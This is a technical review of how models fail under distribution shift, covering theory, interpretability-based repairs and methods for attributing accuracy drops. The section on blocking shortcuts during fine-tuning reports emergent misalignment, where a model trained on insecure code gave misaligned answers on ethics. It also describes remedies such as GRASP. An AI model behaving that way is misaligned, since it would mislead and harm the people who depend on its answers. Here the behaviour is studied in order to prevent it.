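Some differences between hospitals are real differences between patients. A cancer centre that treats referred patients will see more malignant tissue than a screening clinic. Suppose a patch's features are three times as likely in malignant tissue as in benign tissue. If 10% of patches at the clinic are malignant, the odds that this patch is malignant are 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, a probability of 25%. If half of the patches at the cancer centre are malignant, the odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A model that gave the patch the same probability at both hospitals would be poorly calibrated at one or both.

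de Jong and colleagues consider the argument that encoders should represent medical centres, since the images really do differ. They point out that properties such as cancer risk are likely to be correlated with the centre, and conclude that it may be impossible to remove the centre's influence afterwards without bias. They still see this influence as a risk to patients, whose diagnosis could depend on where a laboratory processed their tissue.

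A developer can use the difference in patient populations without relying on the stain. If the hospital's rate of malignancy is known, the developer can adjust the head's probabilities directly, as in the calculation above, and update the rate when it changes. If the head instead infers the rate from the slide's colour, the developer can't set the rate directly, and a new scanner may change the head's estimate even if the patient population stays the same.

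Like domain-adversarial training, ComBat compares one hospital's images with another's, so it can remove real differences between patients too. This is a good reason to prefer remedies based on matched scans. SPECTRA and the robust training of Henriksen and colleagues compare images of the same or nearly the same tissue, so differences between patient populations don't enter the comparison. Matched scans can't correct for how a laboratory cuts and preserves tissue, but paired slides like the British and Norwegian ones can be used to test for some of these effects. If two laboratories prepare sections of the same tumour and the model's predictions differ, differences between patient populations can't be the cause.

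## If we knew which features a model uses, could we predict or repair its failures?

Knowing which features a model uses lets us predict that it will stay accurate in a new domain only if we also know which features determine the right answer. To repair a model, someone similarly has to know or work out which features it should ignore. Some repairs based on interpretation have worked well, but simpler methods that use the same knowledge often do about as well.

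### A theorem about rules that use few features

Suppose every training photograph of a cat or dog has a red pixel in the top left corner. A network could learn to identify the animal and ignore the pixel, or it could learn to give the correct label when the pixel is red and the opposite label otherwise. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but they disagree on every photograph where that pixel is yellow.

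Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) use this example in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* to ask when we can expect a model to generalize sensibly. Ben-David and colleagues' bound doesn't help here, because the two rules make the same predictions throughout the source and different ones throughout a target full of yellow pixels. The divergence between the domains is therefore as large as it can be, and the bound allows any error rate.

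Their own theorem relies on sparsity, meaning that a rule depends on only a few features. Suppose each input has n features and the true rule f depends on at most k of them. A learner picks a rule h that also depends on at most k features and gets all m training examples right. If

m ≥ C · (d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every such h has an error of at most ε. This holds in the source and in any target where the features that f or h uses have the same joint distribution as in the source. Everything else can change arbitrarily.

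The term d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the rules are for a fixed choice of k features. It is the largest number of inputs that such rules can label in every possible way. The term k log n accounts for not knowing which k features matter. It is small, about 21 for three features out of a thousand and about 41 for three out of a million. C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

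The proof starts from the fact that whether the two rules agree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. Those features have the same distribution in both domains, so the rules disagree equally often in both. Standard learning theory limits how often they disagree in the source domain, so the same limit holds in the target domain.

The condition covers the features of *both* rules, which limits what a developer can learn by inspecting h alone. A developer who knows that h uses the corner pixel can check, without labels, whether that pixel has changed in the target. But suppose the true rule depends on a second feature that was constant in the source, so h did not need it. If that feature flips in the target, h can be wrong every time even though the one feature it uses looks exactly as before. To rule this out, the developer has to know which features the true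 rule uses.

Aaronson and colleagues also cover domains that match only partly and labels that no rule fits perfectly. Suppose any event that occurs in at least a fraction ε of target inputs occurs at least r times as often in source inputs. With enough data, the target error is at most (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest source error of any available rule and λ is the lowest joint error from Ben-David's bound.

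In the cow-and-camel example, opt is 5%, and λ is 20% because the object feature is wrong 10% of the time in each domain. The two features disagree in 14% of source photographs and 50% of target photographs, so r is 0.28. Without ε, the bound is 0.25/0.28, or 89%. The actual target error is 50%, so the bound is correct but of no practical use.

For embeddings, whose coordinates needn't correspond to features, Aaronson and colleagues prove a version of the result for rules that depend on k directions. This version requires far more data because the amount needed to find the directions grows with kn instead of k log n. For three directions in an embedding of 1,000 numbers, that amount rises from about 21 to about 3,000, ignoring constant factors. They show that growth in proportion to n is unavoidable in general.

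They also tried sparsity on US census data, predicting from 711 columns whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained logistic regressions on Californians, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and tested them on Texans. These are some of the balanced accuracies:

| Columns used | California, held-out people | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
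| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The last three models score almost the same in California, but in Texas the densest one does nine points worse than the best. Still, a developer who picked the best model on held-out Californians would have used about 449 columns and lost only 0.6 points in Texas. The denser models also used columns whose distributions differed more between the states. The researchers call this an association because nobody knows which columns the true rule depends on.

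### Can data alone reveal the features?

Census columns are already named, but an encoder has to learn its features from data. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data can't determine these features without further assumptions.

A rotation shows why. Suppose two independent factors, size s and colour c, generate a set of images, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

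u = (s + c)/√2 and v = (s − c)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent and normal with variance 1, and s and c can be calculated from them. So the images could equally well have been generated by independent u and v as by independent size and colour. More images can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same distribution of images. The argument extends to other continuous distributions, since one can convert each factor to a normal one, rotate, and convert back.

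An intervention distinguishes the original factors, s and c, from u and v. Repainting the objects so that c rises by 1 leaves s unchanged, but u rises by 0.71 and v falls by 0.71. A second domain can also distinguish them. If colour has variance 4 there and size still has variance 1, the covariance of u and v is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so u and v are no longer independent, while size and colour still are. This comparison assumes that the real factors stay independent in every domain, which is often false (for example, cows tend to stand on grass). The comparison also doesn't show which factor to call "colour" or whether the label depends on it.

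Data from interventions isn't enough if training uses it poorly. In *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) generated points in the shape of a windmill. One yes-or-no variable, A, sets which blade a point lies on, and another, B, sets its distance from the centre. B always equals A in the ordinary data, but they set B at random in the interventional data.

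They trained a network on 39,600 ordinary points and 400 interventional ones. It predicted A with 99.97% accuracy on ordinary data and 58.6% on interventional data, about the same as always guessing the more common value. The boundary for B is simpler than the one for A, so the network had apparently learned to output B's value as its prediction of A. Giving the two kinds of data equal weight raised accuracy on interventional data to 68.7% but lowered it on ordinary data to 93.2%.

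Although A and B were independent in the interventional data, the network's embeddings of them were still statistically dependent. Sreekumar and Boddeti's training method penalizes this dependence, and they report that on face attributes and toxic text it produces more robust models than ordinary training does. The developer has to know that A causes B and which examples come from an intervention.

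*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) tries to do without knowledge of the causal structure. Its method, SaCRL, uses several labelled domains to measure how badly an encoder violates each of the three invariance conditions that Wang and Veitch linked to different causal structures. It then trains the encoder to predict well while putting most of the penalty on whichever condition is easiest to satisfy. The reasoning is that only the right condition is compatible with good predictions.

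SaCRL identified the true structure in simulated data, beat methods with a fixed condition on Colored MNIST, and had the best accuracy on three image benchmarks. The benchmark results show that the method predicts well, but not that it found the true structure, because nobody knows the true structure of those images. The theory also requires training domains that differ in enough ways. If they are too alike, all three conditions may hold at once, and the data can't be used to choose between them.

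Tests by other researchers are a reason for caution about this family of methods. Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is meant to learn an embedding on which the same head is best in every training domain. Medina and colleagues compared it with their own method on Spawrious, a set of computer-generated dog pictures in which breeds appear on different backgrounds at test time. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.2% on the easy version, against 84.1% for ordinary training, but only 35.2% on the hard version, against 54.9%. Kostin and colleagues' observation about realistic benchmarks also supports caution.

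### Removing features that people judge irrelevant

A developer may only need to recognize and remove the bad features, as Kauffmann and colleagues did with CLIP's text-sensitive feature maps, rather than recover every feature.

Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested this on a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies. They made the problem as hard as possible by training it only on male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly. Retraining the last layer on the same biographies can't fix this, because they contain no exceptions. The classifier was a linear head on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The repair, called SHIFT, works like this:

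1. Find the sparse autoencoder features with the largest effect on the classifier's answers. There were 67.
2. Look at the text that activates each feature and the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the job. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the *same* biased biographies.

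They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how well the classifier's answers matched gender instead of profession, so 50% is ideal:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
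| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is the clearest success for interpretation among these repairs. It nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data without using any extra labels. Human judgement also worked better than automatic selection. When the researchers instead used the balanced data to find and remove the 55 features that most affected accuracy on gender, worst-group accuracy was 62.9%. But they had built the gender correlation into the data themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that people would spot a shortcut they had no reason to expect.

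Larger models give a less flattering comparison. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test on two versions of Gemma-2 and measured worst-group accuracy:

| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| Features removed | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| Concept bottleneck | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 92.4% | 90.3% |
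| Trained on balanced data | 91.7% | 90.5% |

Without retraining, removing features did far worse than the concept bottleneck, in which the head's only input is how strongly a text relates to each concept on a list. With retraining, the two methods performed about equally on the larger model. This suggests that inspecting features one by one may not be worth the effort, but it isn't evidence against interpretation in general, because the bottleneck is also a form of interpretation.

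Yin and colleagues also found a faster way to choose which features people should inspect. They fitted a sparse regression from the features to the label and took the features with the largest weights. On the 9B model, this took 107 seconds instead of 908, not counting the time people spent reading, and gave 91.5% after retraining. In their version, people looked specifically for features related to gender, so they already knew what was wrong.

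*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, replaces the human judge with a probe that picks out features related to gender. It scores a repair by the share it closes of the accuracy gap between the original classifier and one trained on balanced data. By this measure, the 88.5% profession accuracy in the Pythia experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. Automating this step makes it practical to compare many autoencoders, but training the probe requires gender labels, which the original method was designed to avoid.

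### Blocking a shortcut during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can introduce a shortcut that affects a model's behaviour far outside the training data. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about ethics. This didn't happen when the same code was presented as educational, so the model seems to have picked up the malicious intent the examples shared, as well as the coding.

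One remedy is to ablate an unwanted concept during fine-tuning, as Casademunt and colleagues did in 2025. The first step is to find a direction v, of length 1, that represents the concept. During training, the method replaces each activation h with h − (v·h)v, which has no component along v. The model can't reduce its loss by using the concept, so training is less likely to make the model depend on it. Unlike last-layer retraining, this method doesn't need examples where the unwanted behaviour and the correct behaviour give different outputs, but it does need the right direction.

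Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object that ablation removes the concept even where the original model used it legitimately. They also want a method that works when nobody knows what the concept is. Their alternative, GRASP, fine-tunes the model twice:

1. Fine-tune in the ordinary way and record the change in each weight matrix, ΔW.
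2. Find the pair of directions, u and v, that accounts for the most of ΔW (its top singular vectors).
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again. At every step, subtract from the gradient g its component along uvᵀ, so the update becomes g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

Training can't change the original weights along uvᵀ. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code, GRASP removed all measured misalignment and kept 98% of the gain on the task. In a smaller chat model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. A third model drifted to the right politically after training on financial advice from Reddit. GRASP more than halved the drift and improved the financial advice. The researchers report a better trade-off between bias and task performance than with any other method they compared, including some that used labels for the unwanted concept.

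Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expect the largest change to be the spurious one because they assume that the shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while the task is varied and pushes them in many directions. They also assume that the shortcut's push is much stronger, because the original model predicts it less well. If the shortcut's average push is ten times as large as the task's, and the task's push is spread evenly over 25 directions, then by their theorem the match between the recovered and true directions is at least 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring sampling noise.

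These assumptions could easily fail for a simple, uniform task. The largest change might then be the task itself, and GRASP would block what the developer wanted to teach. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the directions and using domain knowledge to decide whether to remove them. This requires human judgment, although in their experiments the method succeeded without anyone naming the feature.

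### Training a model to give the right explanation

Instead of removing features, a developer can penalize a model for producing the wrong heatmap. Medina and colleagues penalize overlap between the model's heatmap and a background classifier's, and their method relies entirely on background labels to identify what is spurious.

Much of the method's benefit may come from sampling training images so that every combination of label and background appears equally often, a simpler step that doesn't involve heatmaps. In a preliminary comparison on Waterbirds, the favoured version of the method scored 85.7% on the worst group with balanced sampling and 53.4% without it. On coloured digits, the figures were 66.4% and 5.4%.

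The fairest comparison is therefore with group DRO, which used the same sampling. On the Waterbirds test images, the heatmap penalty scored 87.5% and group DRO 86.0%. On the easy version of Spawrious, the penalty scored 88.1% and group DRO 90.3%, and on CelebA the two tied. The penalty had a large advantage only on the hard version of Spawrious, where the result depended on the measure of overlap. Five measures gave worst-group accuracies from 38.0% to 66.3%, and only two beat ordinary training's 54.9%. Medina and colleagues don't report ordinary training with balanced sampling, which would have shown more directly what the heatmaps added.

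Other methods try to get the desired explanation without labels for the background. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) train two networks in turn. The first, a masker, learns to highlight only the parts of an image that make the classifier confident of the correct label. The second, the classifier, learns to predict the label and to produce a heatmap that resembles the mask.

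The ALIGN method was tested on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. Training on each collection in turn and testing on each of the others gives 12 comparisons. ALIGN beat ordinary training in eight, by up to 6.6 points, and lost in four, by up to 7.6 points. On average it gained 1.3 points.

A further experiment, with training and test images from the same collection, casts some doubt on the explanation for why the method works. When the researchers replaced the learned masks with ones from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, accuracy was lower on all four collections than with no heatmap guidance. (The paper states that guidance from fixed masks helped, but its accuracy figures for VLCS don't support this.) They also tried using each pixel's brightness as the mask. On one collection this almost matched the learned masks (86.90% against 86.91%), although brightness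 doesn't indicate which object matters. Learned masks did better on the other three.

ALIGN also has no independent information about which features are spurious, because the masker learns from the same labels as the classifier. If grass predicts "cow" in the source photographs and the classifier relies on it, the masker is likely to highlight the grass, and the penalty would then reinforce that reliance.

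### Tracing a drop in accuracy to particular features

Several methods use labelled target data to explain a drop in accuracy after it has happened. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) attributes part of the drop to changes in the inputs and the rest to changes in the relation between inputs and labels. It isolates the second part by comparing source and target errors on the same mix of inputs, which is possible only for inputs that occur in both domains.

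The choice of mix affects how much of the added error we attribute to each change. In the cow-and-camel example, with each photograph reduced to its two features, the head's error rises by 45 points. If we change the relation to the label first and keep the source's mix of photographs, error rises by 16 points, and changing the mix adds the other 29. If we change the mix first, error rises by 11 points, and changing the relation adds the other 34.

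*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values for such cases, averaging each change's contribution over all possible orders. Here that gives about 25 points for the relation and 20 for the mix. The method can divide a drop among many changes, but it needs a causal graph to define them. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) applies a similar idea to individual features. It pairs each target input with similar source inputs and works out which changed features altered the prediction. Because it compares predictions, it can't show whether the correct answers changed too.

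SGShift, the method of Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, names the features whose relation to the label has changed. It keeps the source model's score h_S(x) fixed and uses labelled target data to fit a correction:

target score = h_S(x) + δ₁x₁ + … + δₙxₙ.

A penalty on the size of the δ values sets most of them to zero, and SGShift attributes the change to the features whose δ values remain nonzero. In the cow-and-camel example, the source score is 2.20 × object + 2.94 × background and the best target score is 2.20 × object. The correction is therefore −2.94 × background, which correctly identifies the background as the only feature that changed.

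Lyu and colleagues tested SGShift on three sets of medical records in which they had changed the effects of randomly chosen features. Their most accurate version also adds a fake copy of every feature, which has similar correlations but no link to the label, and keeps only features that clearly outperform their copies. The table gives each method's AUROC at telling changed features from unchanged ones:

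| Records | Best rival | SGShift with fake copies |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmissions | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| COVID-19 hospitalizations | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Hospital costs | 0.80 | 0.95 |

These figures are for the harder case, where the model being tested was a different type from the one that generated the labels. Even when more than 60% of the features had changed, SGShift scored 0.82 to 0.93. On the hospital-cost data, 100 labelled target patients were enough to find over half of the changed features.

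With the real labels, nobody knows which features changed, so the evidence is less direct. Correcting fewer than a third of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance in the medical datasets, and sometimes correcting a single feature was enough. Reweighting the data for covariate shift recovered at most 15%. For COVID-19, the top-ranked feature was respiratory failure, which became a weaker sign of hospitalization after the Omicron variant appeared. That fits clinical evidence that Omicron affected the lungs less.

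A model that predicts lupus from gene activity had an AUROC of 1.0 for Europeans and 0.84 for Asians, and SGShift attributed the drop to six genes. A perfect score with only 149 Europeans could indicate overfitting. If so, part of the drop might not reflect a difference between the populations.

SGShift was clearly better than other methods at finding changed features, but these comparisons don't show whether it repairs a model better than refitting the head on the same target labels. SGShift also depends on each column having a meaning. If we rotate the cow-and-camel embedding by 45 degrees, the same correction becomes −2.08 times one coordinate plus 2.08 times the other. SGShift would then identify both coordinates as equally responsible, though neither is the background.
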